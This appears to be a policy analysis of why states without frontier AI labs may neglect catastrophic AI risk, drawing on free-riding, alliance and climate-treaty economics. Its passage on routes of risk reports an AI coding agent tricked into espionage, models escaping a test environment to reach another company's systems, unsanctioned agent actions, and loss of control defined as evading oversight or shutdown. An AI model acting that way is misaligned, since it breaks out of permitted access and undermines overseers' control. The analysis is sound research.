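# Why states without frontier AI labs may neglect catastrophic AI risk, and what changes that

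## Which states have no frontier lab, and how does the risk reach them?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or comparable harm. A frontier lab is a developer that trains models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and in practice these labs are headquartered in the United States or China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that those two countries have 90 percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI and that their companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. Every other country is a state without a frontier lab. Its government cannot regulate a frontier model where it is developed, but its people would suffer if the model caused a disaster.

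Many people suspect that governments without frontier AI labs do little about catastrophic AI risk because they expect the United States and China to deal with it. This may be true, but it is hard to test without first knowing which governments these are and what they stand to lose.

### A line drawn in computing power

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit test of who hosts a frontier lab, and none of its twenty jurisdictions, which include the European Union, meets it. A jurisdiction meets the test if a developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and the total used in training, called training compute, is a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to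 be. The threshold comes from Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law that uses it to define a frontier model.

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so the test relies on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles them, estimated that the first model crossed the line in February 2025 (Grok-3, from the American company xAI) and projected about thirty such models by the start of 2027. Where a developer reveals too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI has inferred a model's probable training compute from its benchmark scores. That method will overstate the compute of any model whose developer found a more efficient way to train it.

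Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the American lab Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. This has little effect on the current list of states without labs, because an overestimate can credit a country with a frontier lab it lacks but cannot hide one that exists. It matters more for future lists, because a developer in Paris or Seoul could in principle now reach the frontier below that threshold, and a count based on compute would miss it. Scores on capability tests are therefore a useful second check.

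### France, Canada and Britain

France is a boundary case because Mistral, a Paris company, trains its own large models. Schwab and colleagues place it below the line on estimated compute, but their cut-off came before Mistral's largest model, Large 4. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported in October that the company had trained Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Four thousand chips running for sixty days give about 2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so the run would have passed 10²⁶ operations only if every chip had sustained nearly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about the theoretical peak of such a chip in 8-bit arithmetic, its most favourable format, and real training runs sustain only part of the peak. If the two months cover all the training, Large 4 probably took a few times 10²⁵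 operations.

Mistral's models also score below the frontier on capability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Mistral's best model in May 2025 scored about 135, while OpenAI's best had reached 147 a month earlier. (GPT-4, from 2023, scored 126.) Mistral's Large 4 narrowed the gap but did not close it, and Maier (2026) judged it "mid-pack" in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. France therefore counts as a state without a frontier lab, though it comes close and has a large developer that its own law can reach. Canada is a simpler case. Its main developer, Cohere, also trains and releases general-purpose models, and Schwab and colleagues place it below the frontier too.

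Britain is hard to classify. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and its headquarters are still in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025, and the index lists its maker under both the United Kingdom and the United States. A test based on where the developer has its headquarters could, if read literally, make Britain a host. Schwab and colleagues nonetheless count it among the states without a frontier lab. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) in effect does the same, because it treats the United States and China as the states that in practice produce frontier models, and all others as dependent on them to some degree. The best argument for treating Britain this way is that an American company owns the lab.

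Britain seems best classed as a state without a frontier lab, because an American company owns DeepMind, though the argument isn't airtight. When the British government wanted DeepMind's cooperation on AI security, it signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, on terms that are voluntary and not legally binding. The US government has far more power over such a company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, and the company, unable to sort its users by nationality at short notice, switched both off for everyone. A similar order to Google would presumably cover Gemini, wherever its engineers work. Unlike Canada or Germany, however, Britain can pass laws that bind DeepMind's London staff and offices,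 and it is unusually well placed to observe a frontier lab.

### What the other states hold

A middle power here means a state without a frontier lab whose market, industry or diplomacy still gives it some weight in AI. A small state is one whose market and industry are too small to influence a developer. The line between them is a matter of judgement. Schwab and colleagues use "AI middle power" broadly, including Kenya and Peru as well as France and Japan, because each faces models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

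States without a frontier lab have different sources of influence. Taiwan's factories make the advanced processors on which American labs train their models, and Taiwan could withhold them. Germany shares a large regulated market with the rest of the European Union. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and labs that want European customers have to take that into account. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) grants that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but warns that regulation without home-grown capability amounts to managing one's dependence.

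Apart from DeepMind's presence, Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute. It is one of several government bodies, generally known as AI safety institutes, that test advanced models and study their risks. In the memorandum, Google promises the institute priority technical access to frontier models, but it could end the arrangement without breaking any law.

The United Arab Emirates has data centres and has agreed with Washington on a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Along with Japan, it leads the world in disclosed public investment in national AI projects. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that under the arrangement the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, and that the chips remain American. Having a data centre on its soil gives a government some say over electricity, land and security, but none over how a lab in California trains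 the model that runs there.

Many states, including Malawi and most of its neighbours, have no chip industry, no institute with access to models, no large AI data centre, and a market too small for any lab to alter a product for. CNAS (2026) first listed projects to build AI computing capacity in Sub-Saharan Africa when it updated its index in August, and those were in Ghana and South Africa.

The groups overlap, and Japan belongs to several. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) draw a coarser distinction between middle powers embedded in the frontier AI supply chain and those mainly exposed to its effects. Every state is exposed to catastrophic risk, including those in the supply chain.

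### Three routes to a country that builds nothing

Criminals, terrorists or hostile governments could misuse a model. The most feared misuse is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because a pathogen released in one country can spread to others. Schwab and colleagues treat such help and loss of control as the only two dangers inherent in advanced general-purpose models. Cyber attacks are the form of misuse with the most evidence so far. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into trying to spy on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

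Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe the case, add that the danger does not depend on access to an American service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and train its safeguards away. Nobody can recall such a model after its release. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated break-in to a company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The espionage campaign was far from catastrophic, though, and it relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A government that fixes these at home lowers its own exposure whatever the labs do.

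That is much less true of loss of control. Schwab and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, define the term as covering systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist or evade human oversight, or that improve themselves recursively. Such a system might start in a data centre in Texas and spread across borders over computer networks. A state without a frontier lab would have no part in the decision to train it and might get no warning.

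Early incidents give some idea of how the risk might reach these states. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The British institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten of its own test runs. The relevance of these events to catastrophic risk is disputed. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports of models "going rogue", since people had switched off the safeguards and failed to seal the environment, and the models were following their instructions. On that reading the incidents show poor containment. But a more capable system would also get out through poor containment, so the objection matters more for deciding who is to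 blame than for judging the risk to a third country.

The remaining route is conflict between the leading powers. A government that believes AI will give its rival a decisive military advantage has a motive to sabotage that rival or strike first, and a war between nuclear-armed states would harm other countries through fallout, failed harvests and collapsing trade. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of this competition, argues that data centres become strategic targets once AI is an instrument of national power, and that this has already happened. A state that hosts them for an American company, as the Emirates does, could then become a target itself. The evidence is weakest for this route, because the model's measures are notional and it does not estimate how likely such a war is. A government outside the contest can try diplomacy, but it has no defence comparable to patching its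 own computers against cyberattacks.

### Two ways of spending too little

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. A lower chance of global catastrophe is a public good, whereas better security for a country's own hospital networks mostly protects that country. Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. People who say that a government neglects catastrophic AI risk may mean that it spends less than its own interest would justify (a national shortfall) or less than the whole world's interest would justify (a global shortfall).

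Suppose, as an invented example, that a country of 5 million people could spend €20 million on a testing programme that would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth by one in a million. On average, the programme would save 5 lives at home and about 8,000 worldwide. If the country values a saved life at €2 million, the benefit to its own citizens is €10 million, half of what the programme costs, while the benefit to the world is €16 billion. Turning the programme down would therefore serve the citizens' interests and leave no national shortfall, but it would leave an enormous global one.

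Now suppose the programme works ten times better and lowers the probability by one in 100,000. It saves 50 lives at home, worth €100 million, and a government that still refuses is failing its own citizens as well as everyone else. In general, a state of N people that values a life at v should spend c for its own sake whenever p × N × v exceeds c, where p is the resulting reduction in probability. With the numbers above, the threshold for p is one in 500,000. This calculation leaves out future generations and any catastrophe short of extinction, and including either would lower the threshold.

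The size of the country matters as much as the quality of the programme. If ten countries of 5 million people shared the original programme, they would together gain €100 million for their €20 million, so it would be worth funding jointly even though none of them would gain by funding it alone. The threshold can also move as the technology spreads. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that if models able to cause serious harm across borders, such as failures in critical infrastructure, became widely available, national interests could move closer to the global interest in reducing risk. In the example, more of the benefit would then fall at home, and more governments that now have only a global shortfall would have a national one too.

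## Why might a government leave the risk to others?

The usual explanation for neglect comes from economics. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that groups often fail to obtain things all their members want because anyone who contributes to a public good bears the whole burden of the contribution but shares the benefit with everyone else. In a very large group, each person's share is usually so small that nobody contributes voluntarily, which is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership.

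A military alliance has few members, and the largest may gain enough to pay for a good deal of defence on its own. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) analyses how the cost would then be shared, using two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that can buy defence at the same price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Big Atlantis alone would buy 100 units and Little Atlantis 40. If both kept buying those amounts after forming an alliance, each would have 140 units of protection, more than either thinks worth the price, so both would cut back. Big Atlantis would stop cutting when the total reached 100. Little Atlantis would then have more than twice the protection it would have bought alone, so it would buy nothing.

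Allies as a group therefore buy too little defence, because each stops buying when another unit isn't worth the price to itself, even if it would benefit the others. Small allies therefore also spend a smaller share of their income on defence than large ones. This effect is weaker in practice, since a small ally may spend some of the money it saves through the alliance on extra defence.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought it pointless to lecture the small allies, because they were only following their interests, and recommended changing the incentives instead. NATO had already done so for shared pipelines and supply depots. Each member paid an agreed percentage of every addition, so a country with a 2 percent share got a whole new pipeline for 2 percent of its price. Smaller members paid a larger share of their income for these projects than larger members did, though they also had a private reason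 to pay, since the country where a facility stood eventually owned it.

### What happened in real alliances

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their prediction on 1964 figures for fourteen NATO members. They found that members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of them on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. The United States spent 9 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7 percent, but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola.

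The pattern soon faded. Plümper and Neumayer (2015) recount in *Free-riding in alliances* that Sandler and Forbes found a correlation of 0.319 for 1960 but 0.099 for 1975. Olson and Zeckhauser had found 0.635 for 1960 using different data, so the result was never very stable. Sandler and Forbes attributed the fall to a change in NATO's strategy. After 1967, the alliance relied less on the threat of all-out nuclear retaliation, which protects every member at once, and more on forces that mainly protect the country that pays for them.

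Plümper and Neumayer raise a more basic objection. The United States has military interests all over the world and would outspend Denmark even without NATO, so a correlation between size and spending cannot show that Denmark is free-riding. They instead examined how the smaller allies responded between 1956 and 1988 when the United States raised its military spending, or when the Soviet Union raised its own faster. An ally that fully matched either increase was not counted as free-riding. All but one of the smaller allies fell short, but the smallest fell no further short than the rest. With Portugal excluded as an outlier, allies farther from Moscow free-rode more. However, this method would count an ally that started with very low spending and then kept pace as a fair contributor.

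Alley (2021) studied 204 alliances from 1919 to 2007 and, according to *Net spills among NATO allies*, found little evidence of free-riding. Statecraft Lab (2021), where Alley worked, suggests this may be because alliance security is less of a public good than the theory assumes, or because allies bargain over who pays. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* describes one form of such bargaining, in which countries that sign bilateral defence agreements can notice when a partner shirks and punish it informally.

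NATO's latest figures reverse the 1964 ranking. According to *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Tallinn think tank ICDS, Lithuania will spend 5.33 percent of its GDP on defence this year, Estonia 5.11 percent and Latvia 4.92 percent, against a little over 3 percent for the United States. The three Baltic economies are small, but they border Russia, and Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed that a country on the enemy's frontier might value defence more. The United States is also pressing its allies to spend more.

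Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of who contributes to an alliance. That is reassuring, but it may not hold for AI. Catastrophic AI risk has no front line, and a system that escaped human control would threaten Portugal about as much as Estonia. The United States can also threaten to abandon an ally that does not pay, but nobody can lower the risk of a global catastrophe for Germany without also lowering it for Malawi. In both respects, reducing AI risk seems closer to the pure public good of the 1966 model than NATO's defence ever was, so the temptation to free-ride may be stronger.

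### One inequality

Cost-benefit analysis gives a way to compare free-riding with other explanations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, use it to argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if it cares only about Americans. A government of that kind pays for a programme when p × N × v exceeds c, the test applied earlier to the €20 million testing programme. This test takes for granted that the government believes the warnings and that nobody will punish it for acting. Without those assumptions it becomes:

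b × d × N × v > c + r

Here b is the weight the government gives to the warnings, from 0 (it dismisses them) to 1 (it accepts them fully). The programme's efficacy, d, is how much it would lower the probability of catastrophe if the warnings are right. The last term, r, is the expected cost of displeasing a power the country depends on. If there is a 5 percent chance that the power retaliates with tariffs costing $2 billion, r is $100 million.

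A hypothetical country of 5.5 million people, about as many as Finland, accepts the warnings fully and values a life at $10 million. Like the country in the earlier example, it is considering a programme that would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. The table gives the value of the lives saved, at home and among the world's 8.2 billion people, and varies one or two terms at a time.

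| Case | b | d | v | Benefit to the country | Benefit to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the warnings | 1 | 1 in a million | $10 million | $55 million | $82 billion |
| Doubts the warnings | 0.1 | 1 in a million | $10 million | $5.5 million | $8.2 billion |
| Puts a lower value on a life | 1 | 1 in a million | $2 million | $11 million | $16.4 billion |
| Doubts, and a lower value | 0.1 | 1 in a million | $2 million | $1.1 million | $1.64 billion |
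| Has almost no influence | 1 | 1 in a billion | $10 million | $55,000 | $82 million |

In every row, the country gets about 1/1,500 of the benefit because that is its share of the world's population. This small share of the benefit is enough to explain the global shortfall.

A small population does not explain why a government would spend nothing. A $5 million programme with a tenth of the effect would bring $5.5 million in domestic benefits, so it would still be worth funding. A government would reject even small programmes only if it doubted the warnings, had almost no influence or feared retaliation. If r were $100 million, it would refuse the original programme even if somebody else paid for it. In the last row, the total benefit is less than one official's salary.

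Little Atlantis bought nothing, and the inequality can give the same result through d, because the next contribution adds less when others have already done more. A government that leaves the matter to Washington is in effect betting that Washington has already done most of the useful work. That looks like a poor bet if cheap and useful work remains undone. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2020 estimate that the world spent under $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk. The figure must be higher by now, but they argue that returns are steepest when little has been spent. If so, a small state's first few million would achieve more than its later ones.

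### How far to trust the sums

The value of a life in these calculations comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists estimate this amount by asking people directly or by looking at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

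Shulman and Thornley estimate that a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. With the lowest value of a life and a discount rate of 7 percent a year, the measures are worth $646 billion to Americans. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the measures are worth about $8 trillion, or twenty times their cost.

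A country of 5.5 million has a sixtieth of the US population, so the same measures would be worth only about $11 billion to its citizens on the cautious assumptions and $134 billion on the generous ones. They would still cost up to $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that some measures are worth funding only jointly.

The weakest number here is d. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world, each consistent with what we know, and to judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Because this is a judgement, a sceptical finance ministry could put the effect a hundred times lower without contradicting any measurement. Shulman and Thornley also concede that AI is the most speculative of the three risks they consider. They take their estimate for it, a 10 percent chance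 of existential catastrophe within a century, from the philosopher Toby Ord.

A programme can also pass the test and still be a bad use of money. If the transport ministry could save lives with crash barriers at $3 million each, the government should fund those before an AI programme that saves lives at $9 million each. The method also leaves out future generations, so Shulman and Thornley would add whatever citizens are willing to pay to protect them. If Americans would pay $5 a year each, that would come to $1.65 billion a year.

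These objections matter a great deal for whether any particular programme is worthwhile, but much less for the gap between the national and the global benefit, because changing d or b changes both benefits in the same proportion.

Cost-benefit analysis is a better guide to what governments should do than to what they will do. Shulman and Thornley point out that a citizen who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the cost and gets a tiny share of the benefit, and that politicians also have little to gain from the cause. Olson's problem therefore exists within countries as well as between them. A government can fail its own citizens even when the inequality holds and nobody abroad will pay instead.

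### When one country's effort counts

The value of d depends heavily on how separate efforts combine. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that depend on the total effort from those that depend only on the weakest effort or only on the best one. His example of the weakest effort was a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. His example of the best effort was several anti-missile batteries firing at one incoming missile, where a single hit is enough.

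Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 6 and 2. The total is 18, the best effort is 10 and the weakest is 2. If the middle country raises its effort from 6 to 7, the total rises to 19 but the best and weakest efforts don't change. If the country at 2 raises its effort by one instead, the weakest effort rises to 3.

Much technical safety research depends on the best effort. Only one group has to invent a reliable way to detect deception in a model, and if it publishes the method, every lab can use it. A small state that repeats what a lab is already doing with a hundred times the money has a d close to zero. But nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so a group that tries a neglected idea adds something to the chance of success. A country with one excellent university department could therefore contribute more than its population suggests.

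Containing dangerous models is closer to a weakest-effort problem, in which the outcome depends on the least careful lab. If five labs guard the weights of a model that can help build a biological weapon and another lab publishes an equivalent one, the five achieve little. A state without a frontier lab usually has no such weights to guard, and a strict law at home does not change what the least careful lab abroad does. The state's d is then close to zero unless it can influence that lab.

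But it can be responsible for other stretches. A country that hosts a data centre where a frontier model runs has to protect the weights from theft. A country whose companies sell synthetic DNA can require them to check orders, and a terrorist with a model's help would look for a supplier that does not check. In these cases a small state's d can be as high as a large one's. A state also gains less from free-riding, since neglecting its stretch lowers its own protection as well as everyone else's.

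The results of testing models, reporting incidents and watching for misuse depend mostly on total effort. More testers find more flaws, and each country adds a little. Olson's argument fits this work best, because d grows roughly with what a country spends and most of the benefit goes abroad. But finding a flaw helps only if the developer fixes it. If a tester has a 10 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw that everyone else missed, and the lab has a 20 percent chance of acting on the report, the test has a 2 percent chance of leading to a fix. A government that does competent work may therefore still have a low d if it has no leverage over the lab.

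### Telling free-riding from its rivals

A free-riding government takes the warnings seriously and could help, but holds back because the benefit would mostly go to other countries or because others will pay. It should therefore do less when another country does more, a prediction researchers have tested in experiments on climate policy. It should still pay for protection that mainly benefits its own people, such as patching its hospitals' computers and stockpiling protective equipment, while leaving alignment research to the Americans.

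A government that does not believe the warnings, or has barely heard them, would neglect both. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that middle powers badly underestimate how fast AI is advancing. His main evidence is the lack of meaningful public reaction from the countries affected by the Biden administration's plan to sort countries into three tiers with different limits on chip imports, even though the plan put India in the middle tier and divided the European Union. Leicht adds that visits from the heads of AI labs have made many European policymakers more wary, because they suspect a sales pitch.

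This is good evidence of inattention, but Leicht is writing about lost economic opportunities, so it is only indirect evidence about b. A government that misjudges the pace of AI will presumably also discount warnings about where it leads. If disbelief is the cause, a serious incident or a convincing briefing should change policy even if no other country changes its spending. If a government's own risk assessment ranks AI catastrophe highly but the government doesn't then spend money on reducing the risk, disbelief is probably not the cause.

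Lack of expertise affects both c and d. A government with nobody who can evaluate a model has to hire at salaries that compete with the labs', and its work will be poor until it does. Unfilled posts and unspent budgets would be evidence for this explanation. So would a willingness to fund another country's institute, since a free-rider would not contribute money either.

Competing goals raise c. A strict law may drive away investment or delay the release of new models, and a government that wants growth and access to the best systems counts both as losses. Such a government is likely to resist binding rules but object less to funding research, which costs its industry nothing. A free-rider would avoid funding the research too if foreigners got most of the benefit. Ministers also have limited time, and Leicht thinks that middle powers are mostly absorbed in their domestic politics. If so,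 their attention to AI is likely to follow headlines and elections at home.

Some governments may conclude that nothing they do will matter. This looks much like free-riding until somebody proposes a coalition. A government that feels powerless then has a reason to join, because a group can achieve what it cannot achieve alone, whereas a free-rider would rather stay out as long as the others go ahead without it.

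Dependence is the hardest explanation to observe, because a government that keeps quiet out of fear has good reason not to say so. Leicht points out in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that middle powers do not control the computing power, model weights or access to advanced systems that their plans rely on. The American restrictions of June 2026 showed how quickly that access can disappear. Silence can also be part of a deal. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that if European allies appear to free-ride on defence, it is because they agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons. A state might likewise stay quiet about AI safety in return for chips.

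Dependence on a stronger power can raise or lower a government's effort, depending on what that power wants. Washington wants its NATO allies to spend more on defence, so an ally displeases it by spending too little, and dependence pushes spending up. If Washington wanted its allies to spend more on AI safety, the same might happen. A dependent government should therefore do more when the stronger power takes the risk seriously and less when it loses interest, whereas a free-rider should do the opposite.

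## What does climate research show about free-riding?

Climate change is the longest test of the theory of free-riding. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so most of the benefit of a country's emissions cuts goes to other countries. Economists have studied this problem for more than thirty years. In that time governments have passed climate laws, signed treaties and withdrawn from them, so we can compare the theory's predictions with what governments did.

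Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates the carbon price (what emitters pay per tonne, through a tax or a permit) that each government would set if it cared only about its own economy. That price equals the worldwide damage from a tonne multiplied by the country's share of world output. If a tonne does $25 of damage, a country with 2 percent of world output would charge 50 cents. Given the actual sizes of countries, the average price would be about 12 percent of the price that would be best for the world as a whole. The theory therefore predicts that countries will take some action, but far too little.

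### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

Governments could agree to do more, but nobody can force a country to sign a treaty, and a signatory can withdraw. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means above all that no member would do better by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

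A made-up example shows why. Ten identical countries each gain €1 billion from every unit of emissions that anyone cuts. Each further cut is more expensive than the last, and a country pays €*a*²/2 billion in total to cut *a* units. If each country considers only its own gain, it cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than the €1 billion it gains per unit. The ten countries then cut 10 units in total, which leaves each €9.5 billion better off than if nobody had cut.

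If two of them sign a treaty, each takes the other's gain into account and cuts 2 units. If all ten sign, each cuts 10 units and gains €50 billion. But if one country then leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit while the nine remaining members cut 9 each, and the country that left gains €81.5 billion. The table gives the same comparison for treaties of different sizes.

| Members of the treaty | Gain to a member that stays | Gain to a member that leaves |
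|---|---|---|
| 2 | €10 billion | €9.5 billion |
| 3 | €11.5 billion | €11.5 billion |
| 4 | €14 billion | €15.5 billion |
| 6 | €22 billion | €29.5 billion |
| 10 | €50 billion | €81.5 billion |

Only climate treaties with two or three members are stable. Each new member raises the emissions cuts required of every member, so each saves more by leaving. Nordhaus finds the same for identical countries, regardless of their number or the damage per tonne of emissions. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one.

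Drafters can attract more members by asking for less. A treaty that required 1 unit from each country would keep all ten but achieve nothing, since they would cut that much anyway. In a 2003 book, Barrett reviewed existing treaties and found very few on global public goods that got countries to invest much more than they would have on their own. The successful ones included penalties from outside the treaty's subject, such as trade restrictions.

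Governments deal with each other year after year, so they can punish a defector later, which should discourage free-riding. But within a climate treaty the only available punishment is to emit more, which also harms the governments that inflict it.

### Tariffs and the Montreal Protocol

Nordhaus therefore proposes a climate club, a group of states that cut emissions by agreeing on a minimum carbon price. Members penalise non-members by charging a uniform tariff on everything they import from them, regardless of the emissions from producing it.

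He tested the idea on a model of fifteen regions, with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the carbon prices. At a target price of $25 a tonne, a 3 percent tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join. Full participation would have cut emissions by 18 percent at $25 and 36 percent at $50.

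His example of the United States shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose the other rich countries have joined at $25. Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States $11.6 billion a year in extra cuts and avoid only $3.4 billion in extra damage, a net loss of $8.2 billion. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining and charging the tariff to the remaining outsiders. After subtracting the $8.2 billion loss, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

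More than two-thirds of that trade incentive is income from taxing other countries' exports. This assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which Nordhaus would ensure by amending trade law. Recent tariff wars make that assumption hard to accept. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, had warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might not be credible or legitimate, and preferred separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

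A smaller club might be easier to start. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models a club in which the United States and the European Union form a core, and other countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the core's average carbon price. In the model, the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination. The United States has since withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, so this core is unlikely to form soon.

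The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is the one famous success of trade penalties. Its members had to stop buying these chemicals from countries that had not joined. Later they also had to stop selling the chemicals to those countries and stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

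Other factors also did much to encourage countries to join, though. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer ones, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefit, even if no other country followed, at more than $1 trillion, so the US government had no reason to free-ride. Since every country eventually joined, it is hard to say how much the threat of penalties contributed, but it did remove any advantage from becoming the last place to make the banned chemicals.

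### What players do when the danger has a threshold

In Barrett's treaty model, each unit of effort does the same amount of good. A catastrophe may work differently, with little harm up to some threshold and disaster beyond it. Economists and biologists have studied such cases in experiments with real money.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the best-known version, designed by Milinski and colleagues (2008). Each of six players starts with €40 and puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing what they have left, depending on the treatment.

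A player who contributes an equal share ends up with €20. A player who contributes nothing in a group that fails ends up, on average, with €4 if the risk is 90 percent, €20 if it is 50 percent and €36 if it is 10 percent. Contributing is therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk, and even then only about half the groups reached the target. At the lower risks, groups generally failed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst result because players lose what they contributed and still risk losing what they kept.

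Unlike these players, some groups in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) did not know the exact target. Groups that knew where the threshold was usually avoided crossing it, even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. When groups were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) derives the same result from theory.

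Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the uncertainty about the threshold. Each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group's total fell below the threshold, everyone lost €15. When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, 80 percent of groups avoided the loss. When it was somewhere between 145 and 155, 40 percent did, and when the range was 140 to 160 or wider, none did.

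This abrupt change follows from how much a chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 100. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents including the guaranteed 5 cents, so nobody acting for themselves would pay €1 for it. The chip is worth 80 cents in a range of 20, still too little, and €1.55 in a range of 10. For the group, it is worth buying even in the widest range, because ten people benefit.

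Early warnings about a threshold seem to help groups cooperate if the warnings are precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. When players knew the threshold, the total their group had to give, was $120, 90 percent of groups gave enough. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 percent gave $120, its average value. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and 40 percent of them reached $120. Others learned that it lay between $108 and $132, and 70 percent of them reached $120.

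With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance. The narrow warning did raise contributions by a statistically significant amount, but not enough to make most groups safe. If each member had contributed $22, a group would have reached $132 and removed the risk, but only two groups in ten reached that total.

When the threshold was uncertain, self-interest alone would in theory have led a group to give about $11, but the average group gave $101. The players were mostly young people on a university campus with $40 to lose, and a finance ministry answering to voters may be less generous. Hurlstone and colleagues also point to a pattern familiar from climate summits. In experiments with uncertain thresholds, players proposed a target for the group, pledged less than their share of it, and then gave less than they had pledged.

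### Does free-riding explain what governments did?

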